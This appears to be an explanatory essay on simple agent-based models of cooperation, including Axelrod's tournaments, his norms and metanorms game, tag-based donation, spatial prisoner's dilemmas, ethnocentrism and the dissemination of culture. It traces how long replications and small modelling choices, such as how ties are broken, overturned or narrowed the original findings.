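| | Adapt to the other players, and cooperate about as much as they do on average |

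Glynatsi and colleagues use "a little envy" to mean a willingness to take advantage of weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones. Extortionists do badly because they try to exploit everyone. Being selective is hard because a player has to find out which kind of opponent it is facing without starting a feud, and cleverness helps with that.

The last piece of advice may explain Tit for Tat's early success. In most types of tournament, the winner's rate of cooperation was close to the average for the field. Tit for Tat automatically stays close to that average because it copies its opponents, and so cooperates about as often as they do. Tit for Two Tats cooperates too much because it overlooks isolated defections.

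The advice about short games agrees with Axelrod's theory, in which cooperation requires a large enough w. But defection succeeded in longer games than his theorem might suggest. Glynatsi and Knight found that strategies that mostly defect became dominant when the chance of the game ending after each round reached about 10 percent. That is a w of 0.9, well above the two-thirds at which Tit for Tat is collectively stable. The finding is consistent with the theorem, which is about a population in which everyone already uses Tit for Tat, while these tournaments included many strategies that a defector could exploit.

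The evidence for generosity is less clear than the list implies. Across all strategies in the tournaments with errors, those that cooperated more often after an opponent had exploited them tended to finish lower. But the winners often forgave about half the time. Moderate generosity probably helps and unlimited generosity hurts, but these are correlations among the strategies in one library. A different collection might lead to different advice, as Axelrod's did.

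A clever strategy can be hard for a person to find but simple enough to explain and learn. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to search strategies that base each move on the previous three rounds. One of the best, CAPRI, follows rules they could state in plain language, such as accepting punishment after one's own mistake. In their evolutionary simulations, CAPRI overwhelmed the other strategies under a variety of conditions.

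### A simple winner or a simple model?

Tit for Tat's success made simplicity look attractive in two ways. A four-line program had beaten far more elaborate ones, and a game with two moves had apparently revealed something about cooperation in general. Evidence against simple strategies is not necessarily evidence against simple models, because the strategies that beat Tit for Tat did so in the same simple game, with the same four payoffs.

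The simple model is enough for some questions, but a player cannot use it to choose a strategy without evidence about the other players, how long the relationship is likely to last and how often mistakes happen.

In the model, the success of cooperation among self-interested players is a steadier result than Tit for Tat's win. In Un peu de math's reconstruction of the first tournament, Tit for Tat came only eighth, but the top eight places still went to the eight programs that Axelrod had classed as nice. When Knight let successful strategies become more common, all eight survived and the rate of cooperation approached 100 percent.

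That general result also has limits, since errors and short games both reduced the advantage of cooperating. Adding errors to Axelrod's model takes only one extra number, a small addition that KISS allows when the modeller has a reason for it. But when Axelrod added errors to the first tournament, Tit for Tat still came first, so he had little warning that the same error rate could change the winner of the second.

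## Do punishment norms last in Axelrod's norms game?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a defector only by defecting in return. This works between two people but poorly in a group, where defecting to punish one member hurts all the others too. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod (1986) therefore modelled a group whose members can punish a defector individually, though doing so lowers their own payoff. He concluded that a norm against defection can survive if agents also punish those who fail to punish defectors. When other researchers ran his model for much longer, the norm usually collapsed.

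### The norms game

Axelrod defines a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise, so it can be partly established.

Axelrod's model has 20 agents, each with two traits that range from 0 to 1 in steps of one-seventh. Boldness determines when an agent defects, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees.

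1. Every agent gets four opportunities to defect, one in each of four rounds. Each opportunity comes with a chance, s, that any given other agent will see a defection. The program picks s at random between 0 and 1, and the agent defects if s is below its boldness.
2. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1.
3. Any agent that sees the defection may punish it, which costs the punisher 2 points and the defector 9.
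4. Agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies in the next generation. Those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. The program then adjusts the total back to 20.
5. Six binary digits encode an agent's two traits, and each digit has a 1 percent chance of changing when the program copies it. This produces slightly more than one mutation per generation.

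Axelrod gives the score of one agent, Lee, whose boldness was 2/7 and whose vengefulness was 4/7.

| Event | Times | Points each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee defected | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Another agent punished Lee | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| Another agent defected | 36 | −1 | −36 |
| Lee punished a defector | 9 | −2 | −18 |
| Lee's score | | | −60 |

Lee would have scored −42 by punishing nobody. The whole group benefits when punishment deters defectors, but only the punisher gives up points to carry it out, so each agent does better by leaving punishment to others.

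Axelrod ran the model five times for 100 generations each. One run ended with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, which he counted as a partly established norm. Two ended with little of either trait, and two with great boldness and almost no vengefulness. To understand these results, he pooled the 500 populations, grouped those with similar average boldness and vengefulness, and measured how the averages changed over one generation.

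In the common path, boldness fell first, because defectors lost more to punishment than they gained while many agents were still vengeful. At an average vengefulness of one-half, a defector with a 50 percent chance of being seen by each of the others could expect nearly five punishments, a loss of about 43 points for a gain of 3. Vengefulness then declined because punishing brought no benefit to the punisher, and once hardly anyone punished, boldness rose again. Axelrod concluded that the norm would collapse and stay collapsed, even though only two of his five runs had reached that point.

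### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. His example is a lynching in Texas in 1930, when a white mob burned down a courthouse to kill a black prisoner inside. A man in the crowd said the fire was a shame, and someone knocked him down with a bottle. A metanorm can therefore support a vicious norm as well as a useful one.

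In the metanorms game, an agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it can be punished itself. Each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the non-punisher has the same chance, s, of noticing the failure. As when punishing a defection, the punisher loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. An agent's vengefulness is its probability of punishing either a defection or a failure to punish one that it sees. The game has no third level of punishment for agents that ignore a failure to punish.

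All five runs of 100 generations ended with high vengefulness and very little boldness. Agents now had a selfish reason to punish, and so many of them did that agents did not benefit from defecting. Axelrod concluded that the metanorms game "can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favorable enough", meaning the population has to start with enough vengefulness.

Axelrod called it a critical assumption that a single trait controls both the punishment of defectors and the punishment of non-punishers. If the two were separate, he argued, agents could first stop punishing non-punishers and later stop punishing defectors. He guessed that the two go together in real people, but he left this as a question for research and described the possibility of metanorms as speculative. Metanorms were one of eight mechanisms he thought could support a norm. Others included law, reputation and the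 dominance of a powerful group.

### A million generations

Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They counted a norm as established when average boldness was at most 2/7 and average vengefulness at least 5/7, and as collapsed when average boldness was at least 6/7 and average vengefulness at most 1/7.

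In the norms game, the norm almost always collapsed. In the metanorms game, nearly every run had an established norm at generation 100. Both results agree with Axelrod's. After that, the norm in the metanorms game began to fail in one run after another. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues later wrote in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod’s Model* that nearly 70 percent of the runs ended in collapse, and that the population took about 300,000 generations to collapse.

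To discover the problem, Axelrod would have had to run the model for far longer or work out why its agents punish at all. A thousand runs of 100 generations would have supported his conclusion even more strongly than his five did.

### Why the norm collapses

Suppose every agent is fully vengeful, and one of them defects when the chance of being seen is s. It gains 3 points, but each of the other 19 agents sees it with probability s and takes 9 points, for an expected loss of 171s. Each of the others loses 1 point from the defection and an average of 2s from punishing it. Selection depends on how an agent scores relative to the rest, so the effect of defecting is

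(3 − 171s) − (−1 − 2s) = 4 − 169s.

Defecting therefore pays only when s is below 4/169, or about 2.4 percent. Galán and Izquierdo showed that if the traits could take any value between 0 and 1, the metanorms game would have just two stable states. In one, everyone is fully vengeful and has a boldness of 4/169. In the other, everyone always defects and nobody punishes.

The first state is precarious because agents punish only to avoid punishment themselves. An agent that sees a defection can give up 2 points to punish it. If it does nothing, each of 18 others may notice with probability s and take 9 points, for an expected loss of 162s. Punishing loses fewer points only if s is above 1/81, or about 1.2 percent. The rare defections in this population happen when s is below 2.4 percent, so the agents are never far from the point where doing nothing is better. If boldness drops a little further,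 agents who let defections pass do better than those who punish. As vengefulness declines, failing to punish becomes safer still. At an average vengefulness of one-half, punishing is better only if s is above 2/81.

Chance can also lower vengefulness. In the simulation, boldness cannot be 4/169, because the lowest level above 0 is one-seventh. If every agent's boldness is 0, nobody defects, nobody punishes and everyone scores 0. Vengefulness then doesn't affect an agent's score, so its average drifts up or down depending on which agents the program happens to copy. If the average is low enough when a mutation produces a bold agent, that agent outscores the others and its copies take over. With Axelrod's payoffs, an agent with a boldness of one-seventh outscores the others when their average vengefulness is below about 0.36.

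A vengeful mutant has little chance of reversing the collapse, because it would be surrounded by defectors and it alone would bear the burden of punishing them.

Galán and Izquierdo's most surprising result follows from the same calculation. When they raised the gain from defecting from 3 points to 10, the norm became more stable and was established in almost all runs. The effect of defecting is now 11 − 169s, so boldness settles at 11/169, or about 6.5 percent. This is more than five times the threshold of 1/81 above which punishing is advantageous, so agents who ignore defections are much more likely to get caught. In the simulation, an agent with a boldness of one-seventh outscores the others once average vengefulness drops below about 0.92. Defections therefore return while most agents are still ready to punish them, and selection restores vengefulness before it can drift far.

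Reducing the punishment for defection has a similar effect. If real norms worked this way, norms that people are often tempted to break could be easier to enforce than norms that almost nobody tests. Galán and Izquierdo caution that this depends on the same trait governing both kinds of punishment.

### Why the starting point stops mattering

Axelrod's requirement of favourable starting conditions holds only in the short run. The model is a Markov chain, which means the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. A state is a complete list of the 20 agents' strategies. Each agent has one of 64 possible strategies, so there are 64<sup>20</sup> states, or about 10<sup>36</sup>.

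Mutation can change any combination of digits, so the population can move from any state to any other in a single generation, though most of these jumps are extremely unlikely. In a chain with this property, the share of time spent in each state approaches a fixed value in the long run, whatever the starting state.

An invented example with two states shows how this happens. Suppose an established norm has a 7 in a million chance of collapsing in each generation, and a collapsed norm has a 3 in a million chance of returning. In the long run, the norm will be collapsed 70 percent of the time, whether or not it was established at the start. But if it starts out established, the chance that it is collapsed after 100 generations is less than one in a thousand.

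The result depends on mutation. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a short online analysis, points out that without mutation, a population in which everyone had the same strategy could never change, so the starting point would have a permanent effect. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the metanorms game without mutation and found that the first generation determined the outcome. Vengefulness stayed high in almost all runs, but in some, boldness did too, because agents that were both bold and vengeful happened to do best at the start. Those populations went on defecting and punishing indefinitely.

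### Payoffs, mutation and selection

Galán and Izquierdo found that several changes to the metanorms game made the norm collapse in far fewer than hundreds of thousands of generations. A norm that lasted that long under many different assumptions might be stable enough for most purposes.

Galán and Izquierdo first changed the payoffs for punishing non-punishers. In Axelrod's model, an agent can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting and lose up to 171 in punishment for it, but it can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. They considered this unrealistic, quoting two other researchers who remarked that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who did not complain. When they divided both the penalty for not punishing and the points an agent loses by imposing it by ten, the norm quickly collapsed and did not recover.

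With these payoffs, an agent that ignores a defection expects to lose 16.2s points, where s is the chance of being seen, so losing 2 points to punish is worthwhile only if s is above 12 percent. Agents in a vengeful population hardly ever defect when s is that high. Mahmoud and colleagues object that the collapse was obvious in advance, because a punisher still lost 2 points while each penalty for not punishing had fallen to 0.9. Their explanation is right, but it does not make the smaller penalty less realistic. Their objection does undermine Galán and Izquierdo's description of the tenfold cut as a slight alteration.

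Galán and Izquierdo also lowered the mutation rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, or about one mutation every eight generations. The norm then collapsed after about 25,000 generations instead of 300,000. Frequent mutations keep producing occasional bold agents, whose defections give vengeful agents an advantage over those that fail to punish. When mutations are rare, vengefulness has longer to drift before another bold agent appears.

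Finally, Galán and Izquierdo tried three other rules for choosing which agents to copy. They thought these rules, which all favour successful agents, each fitted Axelrod's idea as well as his own did. In the simplest, the program picks two agents at random, copies the one with the higher score, and repeats this 20 times. With this rule the norm collapsed quickly, and in the long run it was almost always collapsed. The new rules leave more to chance than Axelrod's does, so vengefulness drifts further in each generation.

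Axelrod lets every agent observe every other. In *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011) let agents interact only with their neighbours in a network, and found that the network's structure also strongly influenced whether metanorms produced cooperation.

### What happens when everyone ties

Even the 70 percent figure depends on how agents with tied scores are copied, which Axelrod did not specify. When nobody defects, all 20 agents have the same score and the standard deviation is zero. Every agent is then both exactly average, which should give it one copy, and one standard deviation above average, which should give it two. Galán and Izquierdo made two copies of each agent and then removed half of the 40 at random. They warned in a note that treating ties differently could change the long-run results significantly.

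Mahmoud and colleagues made one copy of each agent instead, and the norm collapsed in only 128 of 1,000 runs of a million generations each. They give the example of a population from a run that used the earlier method, in which every agent had a boldness of 0 and the average vengefulness was 0.71. One generation later, the average had fallen to 0.55, although all the agents had scored the same. Copying each agent once removes this source of drift, so only mutation can change the population.

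Their rule seems closer to Axelrod's intention, since he wanted to reward agents that did better than the rest. It also makes the metanorm look much more durable. But the 13 percent is a count at one point in time, and the chain may not have reached its long-run average by then.

With a mutation rate of 0.1 percent, the norm collapsed in 20 of 50 runs of 400,000 generations. In sets of ten runs, collapse was most common at around 0.5 percent. The norm never collapsed at 0.01 percent, but at that rate the whole population undergoes only about one mutation every 80 generations, so 400,000 generations may also be too few to see a collapse. As long as mutation is possible, the norm will eventually collapse, though it might be established most of the time.

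### What theory could have shown

Binmore warned about this kind of result in his 1998 review, seven years before the replication. He wrote that Axelrod's simulations of norms had "only rhetorical value" as evidence, though they might suggest ideas worth testing. His main reason was the fragility he had already found in the ultimatum game.

Binmore regarded a simplified ultimatum game as a simplified norms game. Adam can offer Eve an equal split of four dollars, or offer her one and keep three. If she refuses the one dollar, both get nothing, so she gives up one dollar to take three from him, much as Axelrod's punishers give up 2 points to take 9 from a defector. If everyone in Adam's position offers an equal split, nobody in Eve's position has to refuse. Being willing to refuse then has no effect on their payoffs, so that willingness can drift away, just as vengefulness does when no one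 defects.

Galán and Izquierdo say their paper is not a critique of Axelrod, because nobody in 1986 had the computing power to run his model for so long. That excuses him for not running a million generations, but the calculation that gives 4 − 169s takes only a few lines of algebra. Together with the calculation for non-punishers, it shows how weak the incentive to punish becomes when defection is rare. The algebra would not have been enough on its own, because it leaves out random drift and doesn't show whether collapse takes a hundred generations or a hundred thousand. Galán and Izquierdo used it to decide which simulations to run, then checked every prediction against the full model.

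The replication also gives some support to Axelrod's case for simple models. Other researchers could rebuild this one from a short article, find the gap in its description and trace the collapse to a particular cause. But Axelrod and his readers missed the problem for almost twenty years, even though the model was simple and well known.

### Separating the two kinds of vengefulness

Prietula and Conway (2009), in *The evolution of metanorms*, tested Axelrod's claim that the system could unravel if separate traits governed punishing defectors and punishing those who fail to punish them. They ran the game 100 times for 1,000 generations, both with a single trait and with two separate traits. The norm became established either way, with no significant difference in how often agents defected. With separate traits, agents' readiness to punish non-punishers settled about 40 percent below their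 readiness to punish defectors.

This suggests a metanorm can work even if people are much less angry at bystanders than at offenders, which makes the metanorm more plausible. But a thousand generations is too short to rule out the unraveling Axelrod feared. The norm in Galán and Izquierdo's simulations also looked secure at that point, and they expected separate traits to destroy it in the long run, because agents could then obey the norm without enforcing it. Prietula and Conway also changed the selection rule, so that a new agent could inherit boldness from one parent and vengefulness from another. Given Galán and Izquierdo's results, we can't assume such a change is harmless.

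Their second experiment used Axelrod's version with two unequal groups, which he had based on black and white people in the American South. The strong group has 20 members and the weak group 10, and a strong agent loses only 3 points when a weak one punishes it. A defection hurts only the other group, whose members can punish it, and each group punishes its own members who fail to punish. With one trait for both kinds of punishment, boldness stayed above the midpoint of the scale in both groups. With a separate trait for each kind, the metanorm restrained only the weak group, whose average boldness fell to less than a quarter of the maximum, while the strong group defected as much as before.

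### Does the long run matter?

Galán and Izquierdo consider the objection that real societies change all the time, so what a fixed model does after 300,000 generations may have little bearing on them. They give three replies. The model does not specify how much real time a generation represents, so nobody can say where the short run ends. Researchers cannot know whether the long run is important until they have studied it. And a short run can show only whether metanorms delay a norm's collapse, "a question that hardly requires any modelling to answer".

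The first reply is weaker than it looks. If people compared their results and changed their behaviour once a month, 300,000 generations would take 25,000 years, or about 820 years if they did so every day. A norm that lasts this long with Axelrod's own settings is as durable as any society could need.

The short-run results also matter more than the third reply suggests. Punishing non-punishers lowers the punisher's own score, so it was not obvious that agents who start with random traits would come to do it. Axelrod's five runs showed that they can, and every replication has confirmed it. His model therefore remains a possible explanation of how a norm gets started.

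Axelrod's broader claim, that metanorms can "promote and sustain cooperation in a population", is harder to defend, mainly because the norm also collapsed quickly when Galán and Izquierdo weakened the penalty for not punishing or changed how agents choose whom to copy. In those versions, the collapse comes soon enough to matter, without a run of a million generations. Anyone using the model to explain why a real norm has lasted would need to know how severely people punish those who fail to punish, and how they decide whom to copy.

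## Do small modelling choices decide what emerges in other simple models?

The long-run outcome of Axelrod's norms game depended partly on how the program copied agents with tied scores. Researchers have found equally influential details in other simple models. The four models below concern tags, space, ethnocentrism and culture, and Axelrod helped build all but the spatial one.

### Helping those with similar tags

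Reciprocity works only if players meet again, or at least learn how others have behaved. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) reported in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* that cooperation can arise even when players do neither.

Their model has 100 agents. Each has a tolerance and a tag, a number between 0 and 1 that other agents can see. In every generation, each agent meets a few others at random and may donate to each of them. When it donates, the donor loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1. An agent donates if the two tags differ by no more than its tolerance. The program then compares each agent with a random opponent, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring. One offspring in ten gets a new random tag, and one in ten gets a slightly different tolerance.

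With three meetings per generation, agents donated 73.6 percent of the time, averaged over 30 runs of 30,000 generations. With two meetings, the rate was only 4.3 percent. The rate was still 73.5 percent when donors gave up 0.3 points per donation, but only 2.2 percent when they gave up 0.6.

Agents with low tolerance did best at first, because they received donations from tolerant agents and gave few in return. In one typical run, donations fell from about 67 percent to 43 percent within 70 generations. By then there were a few small groups whose members happened to have similar tags. These members helped one another and left more offspring, and soon one group made up 75 to 80 percent of the population. Tolerance within the group then drifted upward until a mutant appeared with a similar tag but a lower tolerance. It received donations from most of the group and gave almost none, so its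 descendants took over. They helped one another because they had all inherited the mutant's tag, and the cycle began again.

Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, pointed out that these rules forced many agents to help. Tolerance could not fall below 0, so agents with identical tags always had to help each other, and up to 97 percent of the population had identical tags. Roberts and Sherratt reran the model with one change, letting tolerance fall slightly below 0 so that an agent could help nobody. Donations dropped to 1.48 percent.

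In their published reply, Riolo and his co-authors confirmed this result but objected that the change made refusal too easy to evolve. The objection has some force, because a typical mutation changed tolerance by about 0.01 and the average tolerance of a new group was also about 0.01, so roughly one mutation in six would have turned a donor into an agent that never donated. When they gave agents a separate trait for never donating, cooperation still emerged, though its extent depended on many other settings. They also denied having built cooperation into the model, since donations were rare when agents had few meetings. That shows compulsory help was not enough to produce cooperation, but cooperation might still have depended on it.

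Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, showed that small modelling choices did decide what emerged in the original model. They rebuilt the model and changed "no greater than" to "less than" in the rule for donating, so that an agent with a tolerance of 0 could refuse an identical one. Donations fell to zero at every cost and every number of meetings they tried. When they instead added very small errors to the tags that offspring inherited, donations at three meetings fell from 73.7 percent to about 4 percent. Before these changes, agents with different tags had almost never helped each other. Edmonds and Hales therefore restated the finding more narrowly, saying that agents that *must* help exact copies of themselves can sustain cooperation if their tags pass unchanged to their offspring.

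They had found another problem when their first version did not match the published figures. The article did not say which agent reproduces when two have the same score, so they tried three rules.

| Agent that reproduces after a tie | Donation rate with 1 meeting | With 2 meetings | With 3 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent whose turn it is | 2.1% | 4.4% | 73.7% |
| Either, at random | 5.1% | 42.6% | 73.7% |
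| Its random opponent | 6.0% | 49.6% | 73.7% |

The first rule closely matches the original results, so the sudden jump between two and three meetings came largely from how Riolo and colleagues' program handled ties. They had hoped a mathematical model might explain the jump.

A further experiment suggests why ties matter. Edmonds and Hales fixed every agent's tolerance at 0, so that agents helped only exact copies. The starting tags were random and no two were the same, so nobody donated and all agents tied at 0. When the agent whose turn it was always survived a tie, each agent replaced itself, copies never appeared, and the donation rate at three meetings was 0. When chance decided ties, some agents left two offspring by luck. These copies helped each other, outscored everyone else and spread, and the donation rate was 75.3 percent. That is slightly higher than with tolerance in the model,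 so tolerance was unnecessary once chance could produce the first copies.

The limit on tolerance also seems to have driven the cycle of rising and falling donations. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003) solves a simplified version mathematically and traces the cycle to random changes that make agents tolerant more often than intolerant. In the original model, the floor at 0 creates this bias because a tolerance close to 0 has little room to fall.

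Riolo and his co-authors suggested that some real tags, such as an accent, may be hard to copy. This would protect a group from outsiders who pretend to belong, but the group's own members could still inherit the accent and stop helping.

### Cooperators on a grid

In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that cooperation could survive among players with no memory, if they interacted only with their neighbours. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds their model, gives the rules. Each square of a grid holds one player, who either always cooperates or always defects. Each player plays once with each of its eight neighbours and once with itself. Mutual cooperation earns 1 point, defecting against a cooperator earns 1.85, and anything else earns 0. Then every player simultaneously adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and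 its neighbours.

Defectors would take over in a population that mixes freely. On the grid, clusters of cooperators and defectors grew, collided and broke up indefinitely, and the share of cooperators stayed around 31.8 percent for most starting positions.

Cooperators hold on because they advance along straight borders with defectors. A cooperator on such a border has five cooperating neighbours and also plays itself, for 6 points. A defector on the other side exploits three cooperators, for 3 × 1.85 = 5.55 points, and switches because the cooperators next to it score more. But a defector at the corner of a defecting block has five cooperating neighbours and scores 9.25, more than the 9 points of a cooperator surrounded entirely by cooperators, so defectors advance at corners. Both happen only if the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is between 1.8 and 2.

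Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), questioned the assumption that all players update at the same time. They started with a single defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators. When all players updated together, they got the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May. When at most one player updated at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

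One reason is that a player who switches alone can exploit more neighbours. Suppose a cooperator diagonally beyond the corner of a small block of defectors becomes a defector. It has seven cooperating neighbours and scores 12.95 if it switches alone, but has only five and scores 9.25 if all the cooperators bordering the block switch at the same time.

Huberman and Glance argued that people and organisms seldom act in unison because no global clock coordinates them. Szabó and Fáth also describe agents' decisions as often asynchronous. But Huberman and Glance accepted that seasons can synchronise reproduction, so simultaneous updating may suit a species that breeds once a year better than it suits people in a town. They also let players act on out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived, even though players still updated one at a time.

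Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that spatial structure helps cooperators under a variety of conditions, including sequential updating. Each side was right, but for different payoffs. In *Robustness and fragility*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) made four changes to the model, one at a time. Cooperation disappeared when players updated one after another. It also disappeared when players no longer played themselves, and when mutual defection earned 0.1 points instead of 0, although in these two cases a few small clusters of cooperators could survive if nearly everyone cooperated at the start. The last change was to let players choose at random some of the time. The share of cooperators fell from about 32 percent to 15 percent when they did so 4 percent of the time, and to about 3 percent when they did so 5 percent of the time.

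When the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was 1.3 instead of 1.85, more than half the players cooperated in the long run, even with all four changes made at once. Scores along a straight border explain much of the difference.

| Version of the model | Cooperator on the border | Defector on the border |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a temptation of 1.85 | 6 | 5.55 |
| Players do not play themselves | 5 | 5.55 |
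| Mutual defection pays 0.1 | 6 | 6.15 |
| Temptation of 1.3, with both changes | 5 | 4.4 |

In the second and third versions, defectors on the border no longer see cooperators doing better, so cooperators can't regain the ground they lose at corners. In the original, cooperators did better by less than half a point. Having each square play itself makes sense if the square stands for a local population whose members all behave alike, but not if it stands for one individual. The original game was also not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection scored zero, so a player facing a defector lost nothing by cooperating.

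The rule for copying neighbours may matter even more than the timing. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) systematically compared several games, networks and copying rules. Nowak and May's players always copied the best neighbour. Other modellers had players pick one neighbour at random and copy it with a probability that depended on how much better it had done. Roca and colleagues rejected the established view that spatial structure helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma regardless of such changes. One earlier comparison had reached the opposite conclusion, but they found that its simulations with random copying had run for less than a tenth of the time needed.

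The copying rule may also explain a contradiction in research on the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli reported in 1996 that a grid increased cooperation, using a model similar to Nowak and May's. Doebeli and Christoph Hauert later reported that a grid often reduced it, using a model in which players copied a random neighbour with a certain probability.

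Even an exact tie between two players' scores can affect how much cooperation emerges. Roca and colleagues found that on a grid without self-play, the level of cooperation at a temptation of exactly 1.4 differed from the levels at both 1.3999 and 1.4001. At 1.4, a defector with five cooperating neighbours scores 7 points, the same as a cooperator with seven.

However, randomness does not always harm cooperation on a grid. In Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022), *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, neighbours played long repeated games and could use Tit for Tat. Players sometimes made mistakes, and they inherited error rates that could mutate. Once mutation was frequent enough, cooperation took over the grid. Evidently, players who can respond to their neighbours' actions cope with randomness better than Nowak and May's players, who cannot.

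### Favouring one's own group

Ross Hammond and Axelrod combined a grid with tags in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006) to find out whether favouritism towards one's own group could evolve when agents were not forced to show it. Each agent has one of four colours. Two other traits determine whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and whether it helps neighbours of other colours, so there are four possible strategies.

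| Strategy | Helps its own colour | Helps other colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes |
| Selfish | No | No |
| Traitorous | No | Yes |

In each period a newcomer with random traits arrives on an empty square. Every agent starts the period with a 12 percent chance of reproducing. Helping one of its four neighbours lowers this chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3. An agent that reproduces places its offspring on an empty square next to its own, and each of the offspring's traits has a small chance of mutating. Every agent then has a 10 percent chance of dying.

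In Hammond and Axelrod's model, 76 percent of agents were ethnocentric over the last 100 periods of ten 2,000-period runs. If selection had favoured no strategy, the figure would have been 25 percent. Hammond and Axelrod halved and doubled the main settings one at a time, including the cost of helping, the number of colours and the mutation rate, and at least two-thirds of agents were still ethnocentric. Roberts and Sherratt's objection to the tag model does not apply because agents could refuse to help their own colour.

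Agents in the simulation come to favour their own colour largely because offspring are placed next to their parents. An agent's neighbours are therefore often relatives, usually with the same colour and strategy. An agent that exchanges help with four relatives raises its chance of reproducing from 12 to 20 percent, while a selfish agent among selfish relatives stays at 12. In a 2004 article with the biologist Alan Grafen, Axelrod and Hammond explained this helping as a form of kin selection, in which an arbitrary inherited mark serves as a sign of relatedness. This explanation limits what the simulation implies about ethnic groups, because most of the people their members favour are not close relatives.

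Kinship explains why agents help their own colour, but humanitarians do that too. In *The Evolutionary Dominance of Ethnocentric Cooperation* (2013), Max Hartshorn, Artem Kaznatcheev and Thomas Shultz investigated why humanitarians lose. Humanitarians competed well early on and led in some runs. As the grid filled, groups of different colours came into contact, and ethnocentric agents took help from humanitarians across the border without returning it.

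Suppose a humanitarian on such a border has two humanitarian neighbours of its own colour and two ethnocentric neighbours of another. It gains 4 percentage points from its own side and loses 2 by helping the others, which leaves it a 14 percent chance of reproducing. An ethnocentric agent in the mirror-image position gains 4 points from its own side and 6 from the humanitarians, which gives it a 22 percent chance. Ethnocentrism therefore wins only when groups meet, which the final percentages alone would not have shown.

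Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, rebuilt an earlier version of this model. They chose it partly because, apart from a few classics, hardly any agent-based models had been replicated by anyone but their developers. Their first attempt did not reproduce the original results, and they had to revise their program before its results matched. But the main finding survived, and this model has held up best of the four.

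### Why cultures stay different

Axelrod asked in *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997) why differences between people persist if people become more alike when they interact. In his model, each site on a 10 by 10 grid represents a village. A village's culture consists of several features, such as language and style of dress, and each feature has one of several possible values, called traits. At each step the program picks a village and one of its neighbours at random. They are more likely to interact if they have the same trait on more features, so two villages that match on two of five features interact 40 percent of the time. If they interact, the first village copies the second's trait on one feature where they differ.

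Change stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different, because identical villages have nothing to copy from each other and completely different ones never interact. With five features and ten traits for each, an average of about three cultural regions remained. Increasing the number of traits to 15 raised the average to 20. But with 15 features and 15 traits for each, nearly all the villages ended up sharing one culture.

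More features lead to less diversity because they give neighbours more chances to have something in common, and one shared feature is enough for them to start copying each other. With 15 traits per feature, two random villages have nothing in common 71 percent of the time if there are five features, but only 36 percent of the time if there are 15 features.

The boundaries between regions last only because nothing crosses them. Axelrod assumed that villages change only by copying, though he recognised that random change, or "cultural drift", would be an especially interesting addition but hard to analyse. Konstantin Klemm, Víctor Eguíluz, Raúl Toral and Maxi San Miguel added it in *Global Culture* (2003). They found that a very low rate of random change eventually produced a single culture, even with settings that had produced many regions in Axelrod's version.

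Suppose two neighbouring villages have no features in common, and one of them changes a feature at random. With ten possible traits, there is a one-in-ten chance that the new trait matches its neighbour's. If it does, the two can interact a fifth of the time, and each interaction makes the next one more likely. Usually the village's own region reverses the change before this happens. But random changes keep happening, and two regions that merge have no corresponding way to separate again.

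Frequent random change instead keeps the population diverse, because differences appear faster than copying can remove them. Klemm and colleagues found that the switch to diversity occurs when the average time between changes is about equal to the time the population needs to settle after one. Larger populations take longer to settle, so less frequent changes are enough to keep them diverse. This diversity also differs from Axelrod's, because the cultures keep changing instead of settling into fixed regions.

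Axelrod's result could still explain how diversity can survive local imitation, but only where cultures change by imitation alone. That condition is hard to accept for language or dress. Leaving out drift set the rate of random change to zero, the only value at which the regions last forever, even though the omission looked like a harmless simplification.

### What replication can catch

In 1996 Robert Axtell, Axelrod, Epstein and Michael Cohen tested whether Sugarscape, a larger simulation by Epstein and Axtell, could reproduce the culture model's results. They had to decide what would count as reproducing them, and distinguished three levels of replication.

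| Level | What has to match | An example from the models above |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical identity | The exact results | Huberman and Glance's repeat of Nowak and May's pattern, which involves no chance |
| Distributional equivalence | Results that statistical tests cannot tell apart | The level to expect of a rebuilt tag model, since its agents meet at random |
| Relational equivalence | The relationships between variables | Edmonds and Hales's version with random ties, in which donations still rose with the number of meetings |

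The level of comparison affects what a replication can reveal. If Edmonds and Hales had checked only whether more meetings led to more donations, they would have declared their first version a success and never looked at ties. They looked because of the gap between donation rates of 42.6 and 4.3 percent at two meetings.

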